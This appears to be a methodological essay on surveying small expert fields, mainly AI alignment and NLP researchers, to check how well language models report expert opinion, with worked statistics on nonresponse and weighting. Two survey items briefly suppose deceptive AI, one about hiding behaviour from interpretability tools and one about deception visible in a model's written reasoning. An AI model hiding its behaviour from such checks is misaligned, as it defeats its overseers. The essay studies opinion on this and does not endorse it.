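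The claim about fewer dimensions is less secure. In the organisers' analysis of the full survey, the first two scales explained 12.3% and 8.8% of the variation, and four more explained at least 2% each. Together the six explained at least 29%, well above the 22.4% in the smaller sample and within the models' range. The organisers filled in missing answers with statistical estimates, which may have made the views look more connected than they are. Still, the models' higher figures are weak evidence until somebody analyses the human and simulated answers in the same way. Shi and Haupt had only the published results of the full survey, and they say the individual answers would allow a stronger test.

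The larger survey is also an imperfect standard, since 77% of the people invited didn't complete it. Its organisers had a directory of the whole target population, so they could compare respondents with everyone else. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were 1.54 times as common among respondents as in the population, and women were 0.77 times as common. Weighting for specialisation and gender changed few results by more than three points, but it lowered the share who think true contradictions are impossible from 54% to 45%. Weights also can't correct for differences that the directory doesn't record.

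Most small fields have no larger survey to compare with, but an organiser can use a big survey of a neighbouring field if it reports results for people who work on similar problems. The lie-detection questionnaire can repeat a few of that survey's questions. A large gap between the panel's answers and those results would suggest that the panel is unusual. A close match is weaker evidence that the panel is typical, because volunteers may hold typical general views and still be unusually keen on their own method.

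## AI alignment researchers: small surveys and the people who did not reply

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Unlike the philosophers, they have no directory of their profession to compare survey respondents with, or even an agreed count of its members. Several organisers have surveyed the field anyway. Any of these surveys could supply a reference distribution for testing a model, but they reached very different people, and where the number of people invited is known, most didn't reply.

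### Four surveys of different people

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran the oldest of these surveys, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, in May 2021. He sent it to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at five other organisations to pass it on. Its two questions were how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity does too little technical AI safety research, and how likely the same outcome is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, but individual answers ranged from 2% or less to 98%.

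AE Studio, a company that also works on alignment, posted a longer questionnaire in April 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) explain in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, first for themselves ("I think X") and then for their colleagues ("I think the community believes X"). Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within five years.

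For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sought respondents by email, writing mostly to authors from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The newest results come from CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. Its report, *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, compares a panel of 14 named researchers with readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Both groups rated statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The panel answered privately before Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) opened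 the polls to everyone in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. In the forum poll, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to inspect a model's inner workings. The panel was nearly balanced on this statement, with an average of +0.4.

| Survey | Date | People approached | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
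| Bensinger | May 2021 | About 117 people working on long-term AI risk | 44 | 38% |
| Berg and colleagues | April 2024 | Readers of LessWrong | About 125 | Unknown |
| Field | Published 2025 | 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors | 111 | 10% |
| CaML, panel | 2026 | Researchers chosen by the organisers | 14 | Unknown |
| CaML, forum polls | From July 2026 | Anyone on the forum | About 96 per statement | Unknown |

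Field's survey covers AI researchers in general, and only 9.3% of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. Their average ratings, such as 1.86 and 4.29, are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. The safety researchers differed a lot from the other respondents. On the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, they averaged 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. An assistant that described alignment researchers accurately would look badly wrong when compared with Field's overall results.

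### Opinions that may be out of date

Views on how fast AI is improving are the most likely to have changed. Bensinger's respondents answered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Field notes that its release significantly changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. Field's own finding that only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI may also be out of date, since the models have improved so much. The same may be true of AE Studio's ranking of research directions, which put testing models for dangerous abilities and inspecting their inner workings at the top. Opinions about ethics might change more slowly. For example, 57% of Field's respondents thought that some AI systems, now or in the future, may deserve moral concern.

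Some wording also goes out of date. For AE Studio's respondents, "the next five years" meant the years up to spring 2029. A model given the same phrase in October 2026 could take it to mean the years up to 2031. The tester should replace the phrase with a date and tell the model when the experts answered.

### Who counts as an alignment researcher

CaML's panel shows how much the results depend on whom the organisers invite. The panel leaned towards agreement (+1.2) with the statement that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is more important than work on x-risks, which include human extinction. The forum leaned towards disagreement (−1.2).

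Howie Lempel, a reader of the report, pointed out that about five of the 14 panelists mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience. Another works on astronomical suffering, and at least one more is unusually focused on suffering. He doubted anybody would say that such people make up close to half of core alignment researchers. CaML accepted the criticism, and its report describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks. The panel is therefore a poor standard for what alignment researchers think about s-risks, though it might be a better one for questions mostly unrelated to suffering.

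Prominent researchers may not be a neutral sample either. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of beliefs, told them to read memos promoting one research priority, and then polled them. The commenter's estimate that the group represented about 30% of the thinking in the field is only a guess, but reading the memos first could have influenced the answers.

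An organiser can deal with this by surveying several groups and reporting them separately. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that did so. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI and was often critical of claims of easy progress, while another had attended a conference devoted to AGI. The other two were a Greek professional association and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Response rates differed, so pooling the replies would have given more weight to the groups that replied at higher rates. People in two groups received one questionnaire, and their answers counted in both.

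How the field is defined also matters. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, of whom 71% worked or studied at universities and only 8% worked in industry. A survey of AI companies' safety teams would include almost none of the same people, so here too the prompt has to specify who was surveyed.

### Were AE Studio's respondents less involved than the field?

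One person who started AE Studio's questionnaire but gave up on it commented that the results should be treated with great caution. The commenter expected respondents to be people who valued their time less, who were more junior, less involved in alignment and often not fully employed in it. Any organisations they led would tend to be young and poorly funded. The commenter also thought that many researchers would be reluctant to reply, or would be less candid, because AE Studio was a little-known, for-profit newcomer.

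The authors replied that the makeup of the sample was better evidence than anyone's expectations of it. Respondents came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. About 80% had funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The questionnaire took around 15 minutes and earned a $40 donation to charity for each respondent.

This reply shows that most of the respondents were active researchers. The donations fit that, because AE Studio paid only for respondents with current funding, and the $3,720 that Berg and colleagues report comes to 93 people. But the reply doesn't show that the sample was typical. An organisation made the list if a single employee answered, so we can't tell from the list how many respondents came from each. We also can't tell whether 80% with funding is high or low without the figure for the whole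 field.

Some evidence supports the commenter's point about seniority. Only about 40% of AE Studio's respondents had been involved for two years or more, compared with 85% in *Studying People to Study AI*. That survey came two years later and included ethics researchers, so the comparison is rough. But 18% of AE Studio's respondents said that they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The sample may have had plenty of senior people, or many people from very small organisations.

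Seniority matters only if junior and senior people hold different views. Berg and colleagues report that stricter inclusion criteria didn't significantly change their main results. This makes large differences less likely, but a comparison of 50 experienced respondents with 75 newer ones would usually miss a gap of less than about 18 percentage points. It also provides no information about experienced people who never opened the questionnaire.

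The worry about candour also applies to surveys run by better-known organisers. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a similar survey in 2020, for fear of making the community look weird. The commenter gave them anyway, but others may not have.

### The worst case

Suppose that 22 of Bensinger's 44 respondents hold some view. What share of all 117 people hold it? The answer depends on the 73 who didn't reply:

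- If none of the 73 holds the view, the share is 22/117, or 19%.
- If all of them hold it, the share is (22 + 73)/117, or 81%.

In general, if a fraction *r* of the people invited reply and a share *p* of the respondents hold the view, the true share lies between

*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)

The distance between the two limits is 1 − *r*, the share of people who didn't reply. With a 38% response rate, the range is 62 percentage points wide, whatever the respondents said.

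These limits need no assumptions about why people didn't reply, and sampling noise doesn't affect them because they describe only the 117 people on the list. But they are usually too wide to be much use. Field's 77% becomes a range from 8% to 98%. We can't calculate a range for AE Studio's survey because nobody knows how many researchers saw the post, but if the field had 500 people, the range would be 75 points wide.

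A model's answer will nearly always fall inside limits like these, so a tester can rarely use them to prove a model wrong. To say more, the tester has to make an assumption about who replies.

### How strong the bias would have to be

The extreme cases require supporters and everyone else to have replied at very different rates. For the true share to be 19%, all 22 people who hold the view must have replied, but only 22 of the other 95. Supporters would then have been 4.3 times as likely to reply as everyone else.

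A tester can work out the true share for any such ratio. Suppose *H* people hold the view and *N* don't, and supporters are *k* times as likely to reply. Among respondents, the number of supporters for each non-supporter (the odds) will be *k* times *H*/*N*. To get back to the true odds, divide the respondents' odds by *k*. If half the respondents hold the view, their odds are 1, which gives:

| How much likelier supporters are to reply | True share |
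|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 40% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 4.3 times | 19% |

If opponents are the keener side, the true shares are 60%, 67%, 75% and 81% instead.

About 15% of those invited replied to a large survey of machine learning authors by the research group AI Impacts, and some groups, such as academics, were around 1.5 times as likely to reply as others. A defender of the survey thought it would be surprising if people with one opinion on risk were even twice as likely to reply as people with another, because the invitation said only that the subject was progress in AI. Critics replied that a survey with such a low response rate can't rule out a serious bias. Arguably both are right, because a low response rate allows a large bias but doesn't make one likely.

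That defence is weaker for Bensinger's survey. The recipients could see that it was about AI risk, some had followed the online argument that prompted it, and many knew that Bensinger considers the risk high. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) took more care to avoid this problem when it surveyed researchers about whether AI could have experiences. The emails to them said only that the survey related to AI. Only 6.2% of the recipients took part, so the worst-case range is 94 points wide, but they had little chance to decide whether to take part based on their views on the subject.

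A tester can also use the ratio to report a gap. Suppose an assistant says that 35% of the group hold the view, while 50% of the respondents do. Nonresponse alone would explain the gap if supporters were 1.9 times as likely to reply as everyone else, which is quite possible for a survey with an obvious topic. If the assistant had said 10%, the ratio would have to be 9, which is higher than Bensinger's response rate allows.

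### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting the replies, as pollsters do, works only if we know the true size of each group and if the people who replied in each group resemble those who didn't.

A survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, is large enough to show how the people who reply can differ from the field as a whole. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) wanted the views of everyone with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Of these 6,323 people, 327 (5%) replied. Of those who replied, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association.

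Location mattered for some questions. Asked whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, 61% of the American respondents agreed, and 51% of respondents overall. The rest must therefore have averaged about 37%. If Americans counted for 35% of the result instead of 58%, the total would be

0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37% = 45%

Reweighting turns a narrow majority into a minority, but even here the correction is shaky. The association's members aren't quite the same population as the authors. Also, only 8% of the respondents, about 26 people, were from Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of members, so a full correction would count each of those people more than three times.

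Reweighting also can't correct bias caused by differences of opinion unrelated to the groups. The strongest correlation Michael and colleagues found between a demographic group and an opinion had a magnitude of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in answers. If enthusiasts reply more readily than doubters within every country and every type of employer, the weighted result will be about as biased as the unweighted one.

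The first obstacle to weighting alignment surveys is that nobody knows the true group sizes. Bensinger knew roughly how many people at each organisation had received his questions, but 17 of his 44 respondents didn't say where they worked. MIRI's share was about right, at 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. But no respondent named DeepMind, and weighting can't correct for a group with no replies.

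Splitting respondents by both employer and seniority soon leaves too few in each group. Four types of employer and three levels of seniority make 12 groups, so 44 respondents would average fewer than four per group. Even in a group of four, one person's answer moves the result by 25 percentage points.

CaML's panel illustrates the trade-off. Suppose, with invented averages, that the seven suffering-focused panelists rated the statement about s-risks at +3.5 and the other seven rated it at −1.1, which gives the panel's real average of +1.2. If suffering-focused people make up only 10% of the field, the weighted average is −0.6, which reverses the panel's lean. But this result depends almost entirely on the other seven panelists, and the weighted panel of 14 is only as precise as an unweighted panel of about nine. The result also depends on the 10% figure, which is a guess.

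For a small survey, it makes sense to weight by at most one characteristic, using two or three broad groups, and to report the unweighted result as well. If the two results differ a lot, the makeup of the panel matters, even if the tester can't tell which result is closer to the truth.

### Questions that the experts dispute

Alignment researchers often disagree about what a question means, and a perfect response rate wouldn't solve that. Bensinger's respondents could add comments, and many used them to explain how they had read the questions. One gave a 50% chance that AI systems' failure to do what their deployers intended would drastically reduce the value of the future, but said the figure would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 56%, and would have given 38% on a literal reading. A third answered with ranges, 10% to 50% and 10% to 90%, which Bensinger had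 to leave off his chart.

A fixed scale would have discarded all of this. It would also have made the results look tidier than they are, because some of the spread comes from people answering different questions.

The same thing probably happened in CaML's polls. Forum readers were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML noticed that those who agreed tended to compare the attention it gets with how much suffering there is, while those who disagreed tended to compare it with how much most people care. The two sides may therefore agree about the facts. An assistant that reported an even split would match the poll, but a reader would learn more from an answer that explained the two meanings of "neglected".

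Organisers can try to fix unclear wording. In the first round of polls, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) invited readers to point out ambiguous questions and false assumptions. For the second round, CaML added clarifications after hearing from its panel. This was sensible, but the panel had already answered without them, so they may explain some of the differences between the panel and the forum.

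The middle of the scale is ambiguous too. A zero in CaML's polls could mean "uncertain" or "no opinion", as CaML acknowledges, whereas the economists' panels record these separately. A model that answers "I'm not sure" could also mean either.

Michael and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral option, but respondents could also answer that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to say. These extra options recorded only some of the objections. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined in its questions about language models, and many respondents complained, but only 3% to 5% chose "ill-posed". On another question, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder comparison, so the 36% understates how many were seriously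 worried.

It helps to ask each expert for one sentence on how they read the question. With 20 or 40 people, somebody can read all the replies, sort them by interpretation and check whether disagreement remains among experts who read the question the same way. If it mostly disappears, the question isn't a good test of how a model reports disagreement about AI.

### Experts' mistakes about their own field

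Surveys have many problems, but asking a few well-connected researchers what their colleagues think can also mislead. Philosophers misjudged opinion in their own profession, and AI researchers have made the same mistake. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from too little safety research above 10%. In his later survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but also that the result cast doubt on his original claim.

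AE Studio's respondents made similar mistakes about each other. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. They also expected colleagues to see alignment research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, a view most respondents rejected. However, they predicted quite accurately which research directions their colleagues would find promising. Perhaps this is easier because funding and publications show what people work on.

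An unusual sample could also explain such errors. Respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, but AE Studio compared their predictions with the views of those who replied, so the predictions could have been right about the field. Something similar may have happened in AE Studio's parallel survey of about 250 people in effective altruism. They expected the community to favour work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's future more than they did themselves. In a discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio acknowledged that these predictions were closer than the respondents' own views to the results of a 2020 survey. Opinion may have changed since then, but the sample may also have been unrepresentative.

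The NLP survey provides stronger evidence that the experts themselves were wrong about their colleagues' views. Respondents predicted what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement, in bands of 20 percentage points. On average, they expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They expected 53% to want more use of ideas from neighbouring sciences, and 82% did.

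Nonresponse could explain these gaps too, but only if it were strongly biased. For the prediction about scaling to be right, people who believed in it would have to be about 4.3 times less likely to reply than people who didn't. For neighbouring sciences, supporters would have to be about four times as likely to reply. Biases that strong seem unlikely on a general survey with more than 30 questions. On the second question, even among industry respondents, who were less enthusiastic, 68% agreed.

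More confident respondents were not more accurate. Those who were completely confident in their predictions were off by 20.9 points on average, and those who were only slightly confident by 18.5. Going by the published results, somebody who chose the middle band every time would have been off by only about 16 points. Michael and colleagues picked controversial questions, which favours middling guesses, but it is still striking that the experts did no better.

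Published texts aren't a safe substitute either, because they help mislead experts about what their colleagues think. Researchers learn about their field from papers, talks and social media, where some views get far more attention than others. Michael and colleagues suspect this is why people overestimated support for scaling, which dominated discussion at the time. Papers also show what people work on, which may differ from what they believe. Most respondents wanted more ideas from neighbouring sciences, yet relatively little work of this kind was published, perhaps because few people knew how to do it well.

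Language models learn about a field from many of the same texts as its experts, so they may well pick up what the experts are thought to believe instead of what they do believe. A tester can check for this by asking the experts for both their own answers and a prediction of their colleagues' answers. If a model had said in 2022 that about half of NLP researchers believed in scaling, it would have been close to the 47% that the researchers predicted and far from the 17% who did. That would suggest that the model was repeating what researchers believed about each other. The tester could not have identified this mistake from the experts' own answers alone.

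## A complete test for a field of fifty researchers

The field, panel and two assistants in this example are hypothetical. Fifty researchers study whether the reasoning a language model writes before answering shows how it reached the answer. An organiser wants to know which assistant, A or B, better describes these researchers' opinions.

### Setting up the survey

Before looking at any names, she decides to count anyone who has co-written two papers on the subject in the past three years or works on it full time. She finds 35 people through papers and 30 through two workshop programmes, with 21 on both lists, so the first list includes 70% of the workshop speakers. If it also includes 70% of the whole field, the field has 35/0.7 = 50 people, and her two lists contain 44 of them. The true number could be higher, because people who publish a lot also tend to speak a lot. She asks everyone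 on the lists for missing names, which adds six more people.

Two researchers who disagree help her write the questions, and each checks that the options include a fair version of their own view. One statement is "By the end of 2030, reading a model's written reasoning will reveal most of its attempts to deceive users", with five possible answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". She adds a few questions on which the field probably agrees, and chooses the scoring method before anyone votes.

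Each expert also gives a reason, in a sentence or two, before seeing anyone else's. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did the same, asking for 75 to 300 characters. The reasons show whether people who ticked the same box meant the same thing, and they supply the list of views for the coverage score.

She sends the questionnaire to all 50, and 20 reply. On the statement about deception, eight strongly agree, six agree, four neither agree nor disagree, two disagree and nobody strongly disagrees.

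She keeps these results private until both assistants have answered, so that neither can find them online or have been trained on them. She also records the exact version of each assistant. Rennard and Xypolopoulos couldn't do this for two of their eight models, because they could access those two only under names that may later point to different versions.

### Questioning the assistants

She gives each assistant two prompts, starting a fresh conversation each time. The first asks, as a journalist might, whether researchers in this field think that reading a model's reasoning will expose deception. The second names the field and the survey date, lists the five options and asks what percentage of the researchers would choose each. She repeats each prompt 20 times and averages the percentages.

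She leaves the temperature at its usual setting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test and can add noise. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

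The organiser calculates the coverage score from the assistants' answers to the journalist's question. Suppose the experts' reasons contain six distinct views, and assistant A's answer covers five of them while B's covers three. A then scores 0.83 and B scores 0.50. The organiser reports these scores separately from the percentages, since an assistant can describe the arguments in a field without accurately estimating how popular they are.

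Combining different scores into one can hide such differences. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with another study's ratings of political slant and found that models that covered more views tended to be rated as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, this could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to use one score in place of the other.

### Which assistant is closer to the panel

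Assistant A gives every option 20%. Assistant B gives 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% and 0%. A's squared distance from the panel is 0.10, as in the earlier example with the same split. B's is 0.04 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.06. B is therefore closer to the panel by 0.04. Because A's answer is an even split, the comparison also tests whether B does better than an uninformed guess.

Both distances include noise from the panel. With 20 replies from a field of 50, the correction for that noise is 0.022, which leaves 0.078 for A and 0.038 for B. The difference is still 0.04, and the algebra shows why. If a share *f* of the field chooses an option, and the assistants state *a* and *b*, the difference for that option is

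(*f* − *a*)² − (*f* − *b*)² = *a*² − *b*² + 2*f*(*b* − *a*)

The *f*² terms cancel. They were the only part of the calculation that sampling noise inflates on average, so the correction cancels too. What remains is linear in the field's shares. Adding up the five options gives B's lead over A:

lead = −0.26 + 0.8*f*₁ + 0.2*f*₂ − 0.2*f*₃ − 0.4*f*₄ − 0.4*f*₅

With a linear formula, the lead is a simple average of fixed scores, one from each expert. For example, an expert who strongly agrees contributes −0.26 + 0.8 = 0.54.

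| Answer | Panel | Assistant A | Assistant B | Each expert's contribution to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 8 (40%) | 20% | 60% | +0.54 |
| Agree | 6 (30%) | 20% | 30% | −0.06 |
| Neither | 4 (20%) | 20% | 10% | −0.46 |
| Disagree | 2 (10%) | 20% | 0% | −0.66 |
| Strongly disagree | 0 | 20% | 0% | −0.66 |

Only the eight experts who strongly agree favour B. The total is 8 × 0.54 − 6 × 0.06 − 4 × 0.46 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.80, and dividing by 20 gives 0.04 again.

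The scores have a standard deviation of 0.46, which gives a standard error of 0.46/√20, or about 0.10. The finite-population correction lowers it to 0.08 because the panel is a large part of the field. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −0.12 to 0.20. The lead is only half a standard error, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes even a full standard error as very weak evidence.

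Miller recommends calculating the uncertainty from paired differences like these, which usually makes it smaller because models tend to do badly on the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this benefit depends on the models' scores being positively correlated. Here the correlation is strongly negative. A spreads its percentages too evenly and B concentrates them too much, so a panel with one more enthusiast is closer to B and further from A. Pairing is still right, but here it increases the uncertainty. Treating the two distances as independent would give a standard error of about 0.06, which is too small.

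### The thirty who did not reply

That interval assumes that the 20 respondents are a random sample of the 50 researchers, but they are the ones who chose to answer. Suppose three of the people who didn't reply disagree or strongly disagree with the statement, and the other 47 researchers divide as the panel did. B's lead is then

(47 × 0.04 − 3 × 0.66)/50 = −0.002

and A is ahead. The exact tipping point is 5.7% of the field. Counting the others who disagree, about 15% of the field would then reject the statement, compared with 10% of the panel.

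A small difference in willingness to reply could produce the same reversal. If the researchers who strongly agree were 1.23 times as likely to reply as the others, who all replied at the same rate, the two assistants would be tied. That ratio is smaller than the ratio of about 1.5 between some groups in the AI Impacts survey, though the survey figure compares types of people rather than opinions.

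B's lead would be 0.34 if all 30 missing researchers strongly agreed, and −0.38 if they all disagreed. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) suggests reporting the midpoint of such a range when nothing is known about the people who didn't reply, because that minimises the largest possible error. Here the midpoint is −0.02, which favours A but is not evidence for A. It is negative only because 30 researchers who disagreed would lower B's lead slightly more than 30 who strongly agreed would raise it.

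So the panel doesn't show which assistant is closer to the field, but it does show that B is wrong to say nobody disagrees. Two researchers on the panel disagree, which is 4% of the field even if none of the other 30 do.

A's answer, by contrast, could be exactly right. If the missing researchers divided 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, every option would have ten supporters. A random panel of 20 would miss a view held by ten of the 50 only 0.3% of the time, but this panel could have missed one if people who strongly disagree tend to ignore surveys on the subject.

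### More questions or more experts

Asking 30 questions instead of one would reduce the effect of chance, but by less than 600 independent answers would, because the same 20 people answer every question. In the table below, lasting differences between people account for 10% of the variation in scores, and every question has the same spread as the one above. The worst-case width is the difference between the lowest and highest leads that the missing researchers could produce.

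| Replies | Questions | Standard error if the replies are random | Worst-case width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.029 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.012 | 0.24 |

With 20 respondents, the standard error can't fall below 0.025 however many questions they answer, and adding questions doesn't change the worst-case width. Getting 40 people to answer one question reduces chance error slightly more than asking 20 people ten questions, and it cuts the worst-case width by two thirds.

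These figures apply only to the questions asked. A claim about similar questions in general needs a larger standard error, especially if several questions concern the same dispute. Miller found that on a reading test in which groups of questions share a passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

Research gives mixed advice on how best to use a fixed number of human ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings of offensive posts and compared a nearly perfect model with a slightly worse one. More ratings per post helped most when the score measured the size of the models' errors, while more posts helped most when it counted how often one model beat the other, because small changes in an error rarely change which model wins. Squared distance measures the size of errors, so their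 result favours asking more experts. But the simulation assumed that different people rate each post. Pandita and colleagues found that when the same raters judged whole batches of comments, accounting for this overlap doubled the number of ratings needed for a significant result on Jensen-Shannon distance and multiplied it by five on accuracy.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for datasets of emotion labels. In all 15 budgets it simulated, spreading a fixed number of labels over many items did better than concentrating them on a few. It aimed to cover many items, whereas Homan and colleagues wanted to tell two models apart. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* likewise notes that the best allocation depends on the objective.

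An organiser in a small field can't increase the number of experts, but she can ask for less of their time. If ten questions brought in 30 replies and 30 questions brought in only 20, the shorter questionnaire would collect half as many answers, but its standard error and worst-case width would both be smaller. I would cut questions before giving up respondents.

Even so, more replies alone may never remove all doubt. If B's lead among respondents stayed at 0.04, the views of the remaining researchers could still reverse it until 48 of the 50 had answered.

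### Following up the people who did not reply

The organiser can instead pick some of the missing researchers at random and try much harder to reach them. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this method in 1946, according to the American Statistical Association. Smith (2006) explains in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* that it lets a survey concentrate its resources on the people selected.

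Following up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply can work very well. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a postal survey in two states with response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers then drew 1,300 nonrespondents at random, and more than 90% of them answered. Payments helped, but the main reason was a shorter questionnaire.

Suppose the organiser picks ten of her 30 missing researchers, phones them and asks only the most important questions. All ten answer, and on the statement about deception they split 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Their average contribution to B's lead is −0.08. The original respondents make up 40% of the field and the ten represent the other 60%, so the new estimate is

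0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × (−0.08) = −0.032

The ranking has reversed, but the standard error is about 0.075, so A's lead is no more convincing than B's was. The follow-up has hardly reduced the uncertainty from chance, but it helps because the estimate no longer assumes that people who ignored the first request think like those who answered it.

She has to select the ten at random, because if she wrote to all 30 again and the ten most willing replied, the same doubt about who replies would remain. The follow-up also has to reach nearly everyone selected. If one of the ten refused, the three-fiftieths of the field that person represents would be unknown, and the worst-case width from nonresponse would be 0.07. That is far narrower than 0.72, but still larger than the lead.

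### Wording the result

Dominitz and Manski show how much a published margin of error can leave out. A New York Times poll in the summer of 2024 got answers from 1,532 of the more than 113,000 voters it called. The usual method put Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote at 54.4%, give or take 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski assumed nothing about the people who didn't answer and put his share at 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. The margin falls to 19.7 points if they assume that between 30% and 70% of those people preferred Trump.

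Pollsters can justify a narrower margin by comparing their methods with past election results. A small research field has no such results, so the organiser should state her assumption and what follows from it. For example, she might assume that at most three of the 30 missing researchers would have to change their answers for the group to match the panel. B's lead in the field would then be between −0.03 and 0.11.

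Her report on the original 20 replies could read:

Of the 50 researchers we identified, 20 answered this question. Assistant B's percentages were closer to their answers than assistant A's (squared distances of 0.06 for B and 0.10 for A). The difference is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.08 if the 20 are a random sample, which we cannot confirm. A would be closer to the whole field if three of the people who did not reply disagree with the statement and the other nonrespondents divide as our respondents did. We therefore cannot say which assistant describes the field better. B's estimate that nobody disagrees is wrong, because two respondents do.

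It is safer to call the 20 "respondents" than a "sample." *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* makes the related point that when most small businesses selected for a survey don't reply, and nobody follows up a random selection of the nonrespondents, it is debatable whether the businesses that did reply still form a probability sample.

If the report covers many questions, Miller suggests a table that gives each difference between two models' scores, its standard error and 95% interval, and the correlation between the scores. For a small field, the organiser should add how many people were invited, how many replied, and the smallest number of non-respondents whose answers could reverse the ranking.

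She should also avoid writing that the two assistants did equally well. Even if the respondents are a random sample, B's lead could be as large as 0.20, a difference this test can't detect.
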